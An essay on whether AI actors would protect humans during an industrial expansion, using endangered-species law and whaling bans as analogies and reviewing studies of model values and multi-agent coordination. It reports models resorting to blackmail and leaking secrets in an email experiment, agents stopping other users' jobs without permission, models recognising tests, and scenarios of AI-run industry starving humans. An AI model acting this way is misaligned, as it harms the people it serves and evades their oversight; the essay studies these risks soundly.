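Jotautaitė and colleagues tested seven models on questions that psychologists had written for people. In one set, two boats were sinking and the model could save only one. The models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. How reassuring this is depends on what the models valued in humans.

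Another set of questions separated species from intelligence. A human and a chimpanzee were both dying, there was medicine for only one, and their relative intelligence varied between questions. People favoured the human every time. When the two were equally intelligent, none of the seven models had a preference. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five models chose it and two stayed neutral.

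If models value humans mainly for their intelligence, they would rank humans below any more intelligent AI system. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest only tentatively that models value humans this way. The questions drew attention to intelligence, and the models might have given as much weight to an irrelevant feature if the questions had stressed that instead. The models' training data probably also included these tests.

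The models had also learned human inconsistency about animals. When the researchers asked four of them to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused 95% of the time. When the sentences were about pigs, cows and chickens, they complied 59% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's urge to preserve to be selective, and these models already have a selective urge copied from people.

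Models may also favour algorithms over humans when choosing which to rely on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models had to choose between a human expert and an algorithm after seeing how well each had performed. They generally chose the algorithm, even when it had done worse. But this preference was not consistent across different forms of the test.

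Small changes in wording can overturn such results. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) followed up an earlier study of how OpenAI's models answer the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. The earlier study's question asked for advice and named the problem without describing it. When the new study removed both features, GPT-4o chose to save the larger number 99–100% of the time, just like the models that had seemed more utilitarian. The exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person may be similarly sensitive to wording, though *Utility Engineering* did check its method for robustness.

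### From answers to actions

People's donations to wildlife fall far short of what they say they would pay, and models show a similar gap. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from various countries or animals of various species. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. Each task was part of a competition in which the winner's sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

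If the models had cared about the outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better when the instructions stressed how important it was to do well, and judges preferred that work 77% of the time. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models did worse than with no sponsor.

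If models' preferences don't affect how hard they work, GPT-4o may never act on its apparent ranking of nationalities, which would be reassuring. But a model that ranks human survival first might not work hard to protect it either, so people couldn't rely on its kindness. Still, sparing the human habitat would often mean choosing one site or design over another, which is closer to picking from a pair than to writing a better essay, so preferences may matter more there. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that how long models persisted at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences therefore seem to affect effort in some settings and not in others.

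*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to one-off questions with their choices in strategic games. Every model gave a high weight to the environment in the one-off questions, but in the games the models gave much less weight to both the environment and their partner's winnings. AI actors in an industrial race would face a situation more like the games.

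People are not much more consistent than AI models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard questionnaire about their values, then asked what they would do in dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The match between the values they declared and the values they chose by was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A gap of this size does not by itself rule out kindness, since humans have a similar one and still run animal shelters.

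Huang and colleagues also found that the ten models, from American and Chinese companies, chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, while people's choices varied enormously. If future AI actors came from models this similar, either nearly all of them would be kind or nearly none would, so having many of them would not give humans many independent chances of finding a kind one. Real conversations show more variety. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of 300,000 conversations, found that the values Claude expressed differed between Claude models and between languages.

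AI models that do well on ordinary tests of moral judgement have sometimes behaved badly under pressure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models control of a fictional company's email and put their goals in conflict with the company's. Some models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that the scenario left harmful action as the only way to protect the goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to preserve themselves. Their motive might matter little to people living where an AI system planned to build a factory.

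In all these tests, people trained the models and described the choices to them. During an industrial expansion, AI systems may design their own successors, which could lose values that no longer helped them compete. More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested and adjust their answers. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by observing models in ordinary work, but nobody can yet observe how a model behaves when people have no power over it.

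The harm would also be harder to trace to a victim. A particular person in a sinking boat will drown if the model chooses the other boat, but the ten-thousandth power station would warm the Earth by a tiny amount, and nobody could say whom it had killed. People who would stop their car for a hedgehog still drive to work, even though the exhaust adds slightly to the warming that endangers the emperor penguin.

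## Advocacy and endangered-species law

Good intentions rarely prevent this kind of harm, but a driver who won't give up her car to protect the emperor penguin may still vote for a rule that applies to every driver.

A rule like this is hard to pass because the people it would restrain usually care about it most. Suppose a dam would wipe out a fish. Each of 80 million households would pay 50 cents to keep the fish, or $40 million in all, and a construction company would earn $10 million from the dam. No household will write to its senator over 50 cents, but the company will hire a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this is why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

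The fish has a chance because a few people care about it far more than the average household does. If 20,000 of them each give $50 to a conservation group every year, the group has a million dollars a year for biologists, lobbyists and lawyers. If the other households are even mildly in favour, a senator who sides with the group can expect to gain more votes than she loses.

Conservation laws are also easier to pass before anyone knows who will bear the burden. In December 1973 the US House of Representatives passed the final version of the Endangered Species Act by 355 votes to 4. John Dingell, who managed the bill there, explained it using the examples of grizzly bears and of whooping cranes near an Air Force bombing range. Affection for these popular animals helped produce a law that covers almost every kind of animal and plant, including freshwater mussels.

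### How the Act works

Officials first decide whether a species is endangered, meaning in danger of extinction in all or much of its range, or threatened, meaning likely to become endangered. The Fish and Wildlife Service decides for species on land and in fresh water, and another agency, NOAA Fisheries, decides for most species in the sea. Since 1982 they have had to judge by biological evidence alone, without considering how much protection would cost. Two main rules then apply:

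- Nobody may "take" an endangered animal, which includes harassing, harming, hunting or trapping it.
- Federal agencies must make sure that nothing they build, pay for or permit will endanger the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat, the area that officials have identified as essential to it.

Private citizens can petition the government to list a species, and they can sue a company or an agency that breaks the Act, even if the government has done nothing.

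Campaigners helped make the Endangered Species Act of 1973 strict for federal agencies. A 1966 law had required agencies to protect the habitat of endangered species only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their main purposes. Most of the bills before Congress in 1973 had similar wording. A Sierra Club representative objected that agencies could take this to mean that their other purposes would always come first, and Congress left the wording out of the final Act. The Supreme Court relied on this history in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, its most famous decision on the Act.

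### The snail darter

In the summer of 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist, found an unknown brownish fish about three inches long in the Little Tennessee River. He named it the snail darter, after its main food. Tennessee had at least 85 species of darter, and biologists were finding about one new species a year, so few people would normally have noticed another. But the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, was building the Tellico Dam downstream. The dam would turn 30 miles of fast, shallow river into a deep lake, and as far as anyone knew, the fish lived nowhere else.

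People had been fighting the dam for years before they heard of the snail darter. The dam would flood about 16,500 acres, including good farmland and the sites of old Cherokee towns. Opponents had delayed it for 21 months with a suit under another environmental law. In January 1975 Hiram Hill, a law student, his teacher Zygmunt Plater and a few allies petitioned the government to list the fish as endangered. The government listed it that October, and the group sued to stop the dam in February 1976.

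The trial judge found that the dam would probably put the fish's survival at risk, but he refused to stop it. TVA had spent $78 million by then and would never recover $53 million of it. An appeals court overruled him in January 1977 and ordered TVA to stop work that might destroy the fish's habitat. In June 1978 the Supreme Court agreed, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". He added that judges had no power to weigh even $100 million against a value that Congress considered "incalculable".

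The Pacific Legal Foundation's critique of *TVA v. Hill* objects that neither phrase has support in the Act's text. This is fair, since Burger took "incalculable" from a committee report about the value of genetic variety. But the decision didn't depend on those phrases, because the rule for federal agencies made no exception for expensive projects.

In 1978 Congress set up a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt a project from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, said the project was 95% complete and its benefits still wouldn't cover the cost of finishing it. Dingle describes in *The Flooding of an American Canaan* how the dam's supporters then added a clause to a large spending bill, allowing TVA to finish the dam despite the Act or any other law. President Carter signed the bill in September,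 and TVA closed the gates in November.

The snail darter survived in other rivers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing the Snail Darter From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (2022) describes how biologists began moving the fish in 1975 and succeeded in two rivers, the Hiwassee and the Holston. Surveys later found more in other parts of the Tennessee River system. The agency changed the fish's status from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022, when it probably had breeding populations in at least 16 places, not including the Little Tennessee. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that often sues under the Act, partly credits changes in how TVA ran its other dams. TVA added oxygen to the water and released the water in pulses, which kept silt off the gravel where the fish breed.

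The snail darter might have survived without the Act, since some of the populations biologists found later had probably been there all along. But nobody knew this in 1975. If the fish had lived in only one stretch of river, only the transplants would have saved it.

A general rule protected the darter's habitat for four years, so nobody had to persuade the public to care about a small brown fish. That protection ended when the dam's supporters got a separate decision on this one species. Congress finished the dam even though Schultze's calculation suggests that the country would have been better off abandoning it. So even if AI actors would give up almost nothing by sparing the human habitat, they might still destroy it if those in charge wanted a particular project for other reasons. Eight billion people would also have no other planet to move to, whereas biologists could move the darter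 to another river.

### Whether the snail darter exists

In 2025 Ghezelayagh and colleagues concluded in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886, and not a separate species. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Thomas Near, one of the senior researchers, as saying, "There is, technically, no snail darter." The Center for Biological Diversity said in a 2025 statement that Republican politicians who wanted to weaken the Act had taken an interest in the finding.

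It may not have changed the legal result. As Legal Planet (2025) points out, the Act also covers subspecies and distinct populations, so the government might have listed the fish anyway. Still, a law that protects a category depends on who decides what belongs to it. Any rule that made AI actors spare humans would have to specify whether it covered uploaded or redesigned people.

### Extinctions and recoveries under the Act

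Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions in 45 years. They assumed that a listed species would have a 67% chance of dying out within a century if nobody protected it. Species had been on the list for 25 years on average, so the calculation was:

expected extinctions = number of species × 0.67 × 0.25

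About 293 of the 1,747 species and populations examined were expected to disappear. Only 26 had disappeared after listing, and 22 of those may still exist.

The 67% figure is a general estimate for species in the Red List's Endangered category, not one based on studies of these particular species. But even if it is much too high, the Act probably prevented many extinctions. Losing 26 species in 25 years corresponds to a risk of about 6% a century, less than a tenth of what Greenwald and colleagues assumed. Many of these species had very few members left, so their risk without protection was probably well above 6%. Some of the credit belongs to other laws and to charities. All four researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, so they have a reason to want the Act to look successful.

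Few species have recovered. *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson 2022) counts 54 recoveries in the Act's first 48 years, about 3% of listed species. This is partly because recovery takes so long. According to an earlier study cited by Greenwald and colleagues, birds had been listed for 36 years on average, but their official recovery plans allowed 63.

Eberhard and colleagues give two other reasons. The first is that help comes late. Of the vertebrates the government listed between 1985 and 1991, half had no more than 1,075 animals left, and half of the plants had fewer than 120. The numbers were not clearly better for species listed between 1992 and 2020. The government is supposed to decide on a petition within two years, but the typical wait was 9.1 years for species proposed between 2000 and 2009. It was 3 years for those proposed between 2010 and 2020, partly because the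 figures leave out species still waiting when the study ended in 2020.

Greenwald and colleagues count 47 species that died out while the government was considering whether to list them. In *How many species in the United States warrant consideration*, Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) found 2,204 unlisted species that face known threats and may need protection, compared with 1,682 listed species.

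The other reason is that the budget for managing listed species has not kept up with their number. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by nearly half per species between 1985 and 2020. Greenwald and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spends about 3% of what its own recovery plans would require.

It's hard to tell how much difference more money would make. Gibbs and Currie (2012), in *Protecting Endangered Species*, examined 1,179 listed species and found that recovery was at best very weakly related to funding, recovery plans or critical habitat. But the government may spend most on the species in the worst trouble, which would hide some of the benefit. Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2007) tried to correct for this in *The effectiveness of the US Endangered Species Act* by matching listed species with similar unlisted ones. They found that listing helped species that received substantial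 funds, but species listed without such funds did worse than they would have unlisted.

### Who chooses the species

Private groups propose most of the species the government now lists, and often have to sue before it acts. Critics complain that this lets campaigners choose species to block projects they dislike, as opponents of the Tellico Dam arguably did.

Berry Brosi and Eric Biber tested this in *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2012) by comparing species that citizens had proposed or sued over with species that the Fish and Wildlife Service had chosen itself. The citizens' species were more likely to conflict with development, as the critics would expect, but they were also in greater danger on average. An agency may prefer to avoid species whose protection would anger landowners and members of Congress, while outsiders don't have that reason to hold back.

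### Landowners who cut their trees early

The Act can also give people a reason to destroy habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. If the birds settle on private land, the owner may lose the right to cut the trees, so it can pay to cut them before any woodpeckers arrive.

Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found signs of this in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), which used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Owners whose land was closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut down their trees, and they did so when the trees were younger. The cutting was generally legal because no woodpeckers lived there yet.

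This may help explain why listing species without funding seemed to do harm. In 1995 the government began offering landowners in the area safe harbour agreements. An owner who looked after woodpecker habitat would face no new restrictions if more birds moved in. The number of woodpeckers has since increased, and the government changed the bird's status from endangered to threatened in 2024.

AI actors could respond to a planned limit on heat or land use in the same way. If they expected the limit to take effect in two years and to exempt existing factories, they would have a strong reason to build as many as they could before then. An industry that doubled every year would be four times as large by then.

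### Whaling beyond any country's borders

Congress could give orders to TVA and to pine growers in North Carolina, but no government rules the open ocean, where most whaling took place. Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, moving to another species when one became scarce. According to Resilience, they killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and 1962 as sailing crews had in the previous two centuries, and then the same number again in the next ten years.

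The whaling countries agreed in 1946 to create the International Whaling Commission, partly to preserve the industry. For years it set a single catch limit for all the fleets in the Antarctic, so each fleet raced to catch as much as possible before the total reached the limit. The Soviet Union also falsified its reports, leaving out nearly 179,000 of the more than half a million whales it killed in the twentieth century.

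By the end of the 1960s, Britain, the Netherlands and Norway had stopped sending whaling fleets to the Antarctic because they could no longer find enough whales to make a profit. Meanwhile, whales were becoming popular. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released an album of humpback songs that sold very well, and from 1975 Greenpeace activists steered small boats between whales and harpoons.

Campaigners also encouraged countries with no whalers to join the Commission. It had about 15 members in the early 1970s and nearly 40 by 1982, including Switzerland, which has no coast. A ban needed three-quarters of the votes, and in 1982 one passed by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. It took effect from the 1985–86 season. Most of the countries that voted for it gave up little or nothing.

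The countries with something to lose could refuse, because a member that objects to a decision within 90 days doesn't have to follow it, as Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected, and Norway never withdrew its objection. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

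Japan agreed to stop commercial whaling because the United States could hurt its fishing industry. Japanese boats caught a lot of fish in American waters, and American law allowed the government to reduce their share if Japan undermined the Commission. Quimbee's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* describes the resulting deal, in which the United States would let Japan exceed the Commission's limits for a time and Japan would stop commercial whaling in 1988. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the government had to impose the penalty, but the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four.

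The threat soon stopped working, because by then the United States was reserving those fish for its own fleet. Japan kept whaling under an exception for scientific research and sold the meat. In 2019 it left the Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Even so, whalers now kill far fewer whales. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). That is about 1,100 a year, compared with an average of 29,000 a year for all whalers in the twentieth century. The International Whaling Commission has recorded no blue whale catches since the ban.

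The humpback has recovered best. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (2019) that the population off eastern South America fell from about 27,000 in 1830 to about 450 in the 1950s. It has since grown back to about 25,000. The Commission had already banned the hunting of humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963, so the 1982 ban didn't start this recovery. Soviet ships ignored the 1963 ban for years, and the Commission had no foreign observers on board to catch them until 1972. The 1982 ban may have helped by stopping whalers from returning once there were humpbacks worth hunting again.

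### Whether petroleum saved the whales

In the nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps until kerosene replaced it. In 1861 the magazine *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of sperm whales at a ball celebrating the discovery of oil wells in Pennsylvania. If petroleum saved the whales, campaigners and treaties deserve much less credit.

The sociologist Richard York rejected this story in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017). Most of the killing came after the discovery of petroleum, and petroleum helped make it possible. Sailing ships could rarely catch the fast blue and fin whales, but ships with engines could. Companies also found new uses for whale oil, such as soap, explosives and margarine. Food manufacturers still wanted it because "human beings couldn't eat petroleum," as the historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey put it in a passage quoted by Fielding, a geographer who studies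 whaling.

In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath accept that petroleum made modern whaling possible, but they argue that substitutes came before effective laws. Coal gas, lard oil and kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps without any ban. The Whaling Commission later failed for decades to control the hunt. In 1971 some lubricant makers reported that they could replace sperm oil in industrial greases at a similar price, and a year later Congress banned most killing of marine mammals.

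A 1969 law banned imports of species on the United States' endangered list, and the sperm whale was listed in 1970. When lubricant makers met in 1971, they already knew they were losing their supply of sperm whale oil. Chemists had patented some substitutes as early as 1939, but the import ban gave companies a much stronger reason to use them.

The scarcity of whales may also have mattered more than either side acknowledges. *Whale blubber and horse manure* argues that American whaling declined before kerosene arrived because crews could no longer find enough whales. Messinger and Trembath reply that sperm whale numbers had fallen only modestly and that cheap British coal better explains the industry's decline. Scarcity was clearly important a century later, when European fleets left the Antarctic.

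Substitutes probably made the whaling ban easier to pass, because fewer companies still needed whales. But for most of the century people used petroleum to kill more whales. Similarly, robots that could build industry in space to replace the Earth's could also cover the Earth with factories first.

### Losing protection

A species can lose some protection because it has recovered. In December 2024 the members of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, voted to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected", and the change took effect in March 2025. The EU changed its own law to match in June. National governments may now allow more hunting, as long as they keep wolf populations healthy, or they may keep stricter rules.

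Weakening the wolf's protection is unlikely to endanger the species in Europe, which has more than 20,000 wolves, but it reverses the politics that protected the wolf in the first place. Farmers who lose sheep care a great deal about the issue, while most people who like wolves care only a little and live far away. A rule that preserves a species can still let people shoot many of its members, so humans would need a rule that protected each person.

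Congress has made some changes to endangered-species protections through spending bills, which few legislators will vote down to save one animal. It used one to allow the Tellico Dam to be finished, and another in 2011 to remove wolves in Montana and Idaho from the endangered-species list.

Officials can also change what the Endangered Species Act means without a vote in Congress. For decades they interpreted the ban on "harming" an endangered animal to include serious damage to its habitat that killed or injured it. The Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in 1995. The Trump administration proposed dropping it in April 2025 and did so in July 2026. The change took effect on September 14, according to *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection* (Jones, 2026). Damage to habitat now counts as "take" only if there is evidence of direct injury or death.

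The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) overstates the effect of the administration's action when it says that nearly all habitat protection is removed. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying critical habitat, though that duty doesn't apply to a private landowner who needs no federal money or permit. In November 2025, the administration also proposed letting officials refer to economic effects when they decide whether to list a species.

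The dispute over "harm" matters for humans in an industrial expansion because a law against killing them might not stop AI actors from overheating the Earth unless it also covered damage to their habitat.

### What the law needed

Wildlife can't petition, sue or vote, so its protection depended on what people and their institutions could do:

- Advocates needed standing, meaning the right to bring a case. Caring about a species is not enough for this. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court turned away two women who had travelled to see the habitats of endangered animals abroad and hoped to return some day. They had no definite plans to go back, so the Court held that they had not shown an injury of their own. Someone who values an animal's existence but never expects to see it would have an even weaker case.
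- Courts had to be willing to rule against the government, and the government had to obey. TVA was itself part of the federal government, and it left a nearly finished dam open for more than two and a half years because judges told it to.
- Penalties had to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. Under the Endangered Species Act, someone who knowingly kills an endangered animal can face a year in prison and a $50,000 fine. Japan risked losing valuable fishing grounds, but only while the United States still let foreign boats use them.
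- Somebody stronger than the people under restraint had to enforce the rules. A timber company can't defeat the US government, so it obeys or looks for a loophole. No such power stood over the Soviet whaling fleet, which could ignore the ban on killing humpbacks for as long as its own government let it.

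## Who would make and enforce protection among AI systems

AI actors might be in the same position as the whaling countries, with nobody above them to enforce a rule. Even if most of them mildly wanted to keep humans alive, they might not limit their own factories without a law. Each would keep all the profit from its own factory, while the harm to the human habitat would matter to every actor that cared about humans.

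Suppose there are 100 AI actors, and a new factory earns its owner 10 units of wealth. The factory also slightly harms the habitat, and each actor would give up 1 unit to prevent that harm. The owner gains 10 and loses only 1, so it builds. But if all 100 actors build a factory, each gains 10 from its own and loses 100 from the combined harm. By its own standards, each is 90 units worse off than if nobody had built.

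Let g be what a factory earns its owner, v what each actor would give up to prevent the harm, and n the number of actors. An actor builds if

g > v

but they would all prefer that nobody built such factories if

n × v > g

With 100 mildly concerned actors, any factory that earns between 1 and 100 times v would therefore still get built. A single actor with their combined wealth, willing to give up the same share of it, would build none of these factories.

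### Production that nobody controls

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one of his stories, companies hand management over to AI systems because automated companies grow faster. These companies trade mostly with one another, and eventually can mine, build and sell without anything from outside. Over time they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

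No company plans this. If one slowed down to protect the water, another would take its customers, so kinder managers would change very little. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning its outcome is much the same whichever agents carry out each part.

But the companies may still have human shareholders, who need oxygen to breathe. The example of the 100 factories suggests that AI managers might use up the oxygen even if they served these shareholders faithfully. A shareholder receives her company's profits but suffers only a tiny part of the damage it does. She may want every company to stop, but she gains almost nothing by stopping hers alone, so she needs a government that can stop them all.

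*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which humans have lost control of their governments. People befriend their household robots, and many countries give robots legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and soon they make and buy most of the world's goods and outnumber human voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and machinery becomes more profitable than growing food. Some people protest violently, and machines kill them. Most of the others starve within a few years.

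They offer this as a possibility to prevent, not a forecast, and parts of it are hard to believe. For example, the robots have pledged their earnings to charity, yet apparently no charity feeds the hungry. But almost everything before the protests could be legal. Landowners put their fields to the most profitable use and voters choose AI politicians, so even a court that enforced property and election law perfectly might have no reason to step in.

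### Experiments with AI agents

Nobody can test this on AI actors that own mines, but researchers have given today's AI agents smaller things to share. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for one resource. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers wanted their changes merged before a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or friends shared a food order or a travel booking.

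Sometimes one agent acted for everyone. Other times each person had their own agent, and the agents could usually message each other. Each request was within the ability of a good model, so differences in the results should mostly reflect how well the agents worked together.

| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everybody | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
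| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

When the agents sharing the AI budget could not talk, they achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

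Greed explains little of this, because most agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams also had different jobs to do. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs came first.

The OpenAI and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall. An AI actor could similarly raise total output by taking over a wheat field, but the people who ate the wheat would be worse off.

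When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own, the teams sharing the AI budget did better at every size, even if the leader could only give advice. In the food and travel scenarios, letting only a leader place the final order didn't help. Agents often placed orders before reading messages from the others, and written rules against this helped only somewhat. A check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. With the check, Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

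A rule worked better when the software enforced it. But the researchers owned the software, and no agent could refuse the check or build a rival system without that check. AI actors with their own factories might be able to do both.

The simulations also left out much of what makes an industrial race dangerous. They covered hours or days, no resource was permanently lost, and the agents gained no lasting power by winning. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to judge whether agents had consented to interference, without checking those judgements against human ones. More capable systems may also negotiate much better. The experiments are good evidence that agents can each serve their own users well and still produce a bad result together, but weak evidence about how often AI actors would do so.

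An older experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), came closer to the problem of a shared habitat. Piatti and colleagues let AI agents fish from a lake where the fish could recover only if the agents left enough of them. The best model kept the fishery going in only about half the runs. Agents did better when they considered what would happen if everybody fished as they did. Those models are far behind today's, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems.

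AI actors might also think too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose separately how to use a shared resource and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol averaged 6.0 jobs. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent also received the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. The different numbers seem to have helped the agents avoid all making the same choice.

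It could also help if AI actors thought alike. If one knew that the 99 others would decide exactly as it did, it would be choosing between 100 factories and none, and even mild concern for humans would lead it to hold back. This would not work if a few actors thought differently and kept building.

### Advocates, courts and penalties

Humans have some advantages over wildlife in getting protective rules made and enforced. They can speak for themselves, and they could also train some AI systems to act as their lawyers and inspectors. These systems would need to be independent of the companies they watched, or they might avoid conflict, as US officials have tended to do when deciding which species to list for protection.

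Humans can already bring cases in court, but it is difficult to win when many parties caused the harm together. In 2008 the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued about two dozen energy companies because the loss of sea ice had exposed it to storms that were washing its land away. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because the villagers couldn't trace their loss to any particular company and so had no standing. An appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. A farmer whose crops failed because 10,000 AI-run power stations had warmed the air might also be unable to trace the loss to any particular station.

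Other courts have been more willing to act. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, even though the country caused only a small part of the warming.

A court can also fine a company or seize its data centre. But if an AI system answers to no owner and legally owns nothing, the court may have nobody to punish and no property to take.

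AI actors without a common government could still punish one another. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. AI actors could similarly refuse to sell chips to any that broke a limit on heat. This would work best early in an industrial expansion, while few of them could make everything they needed. Later they might have to use force, and a war could damage the habitat they were trying to protect.

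AI systems enforcing protection should at least notice violations more easily than the International Whaling Commission did, because a satellite can detect the heat from a large power station.

Sanctions and satellites will help only if enough AI actors want to use them. People keep the ozone agreement partly because they need the ozone layer themselves, whereas AI actors would be enforcing a limit on heat for someone else's benefit.

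### The preserves in *AI 2040*

Humans could avoid relying on this goodwill by making the rules first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how they might do it. Greenblatt and five co-authors recommend its course of action, which they call Plan A, but don't expect governments to follow it. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

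In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts, pause there, and delay superintelligence until 2040. By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory:

- Industrial zones contain huge mines and factories full of robots, with no people.
- "Arcologies" are giant towers surrounded by nature, where people live.
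- Historic and nature preserves cover everything else, which is 99% of the world. Places such as Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025.

This would protect a share of the world more than five times the share of land protected today. But the preserves are mostly what is left after industry has chosen its sites, so they somewhat resemble parks of rock and ice. The remaining 1% of the land would still be about as large as Mongolia.

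Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, the United States and China negotiate the rules. Other countries join as observers, with some influence, in exchange for a share of the benefits. All of them monitor the industrial zones. Each country regulates its own companies and checks on the others, and there is no world regulator.

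Alexander would confine industry to zones mainly for security. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Somebody could also use new technology to make biological weapons. Monitored zones help with both dangers, and they also keep enormous factories away from people's homes. This could make the preserves more secure than most parks, because each government would have a selfish reason to stop the other from building outside the zones. But that reason would disappear if the two governments no longer feared each other, or if both wanted more land.

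If one side breaks the agreement and the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computing hardware. This penalty might deter a government that valued its data centres, but one that expected to win a race quickly might take the risk.

The agreement also limits how fast countries can make robots and chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, reports that the United States would be allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and that a permit for one costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on each country's existing robots. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

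*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, another LessWrong post, points out that countries are already struggling to meet their 30% conservation target, and that the scenario never explains who pushes for 99% or why people leave the places where they live now.

The post discusses two possible explanations. People might move to the towers because there is little work elsewhere. Nobody would then be left to repair old buildings or maintain the paths in Yosemite, and much of the land would go wild. Or governments might negotiate which places to preserve. Somebody would then have to decide whose neighbourhood became a warehouse, and rich communities would probably do best. According to the post, AI probably couldn't solve these problems easily, since much of the knowledge needed to look after a place is local and unwritten.

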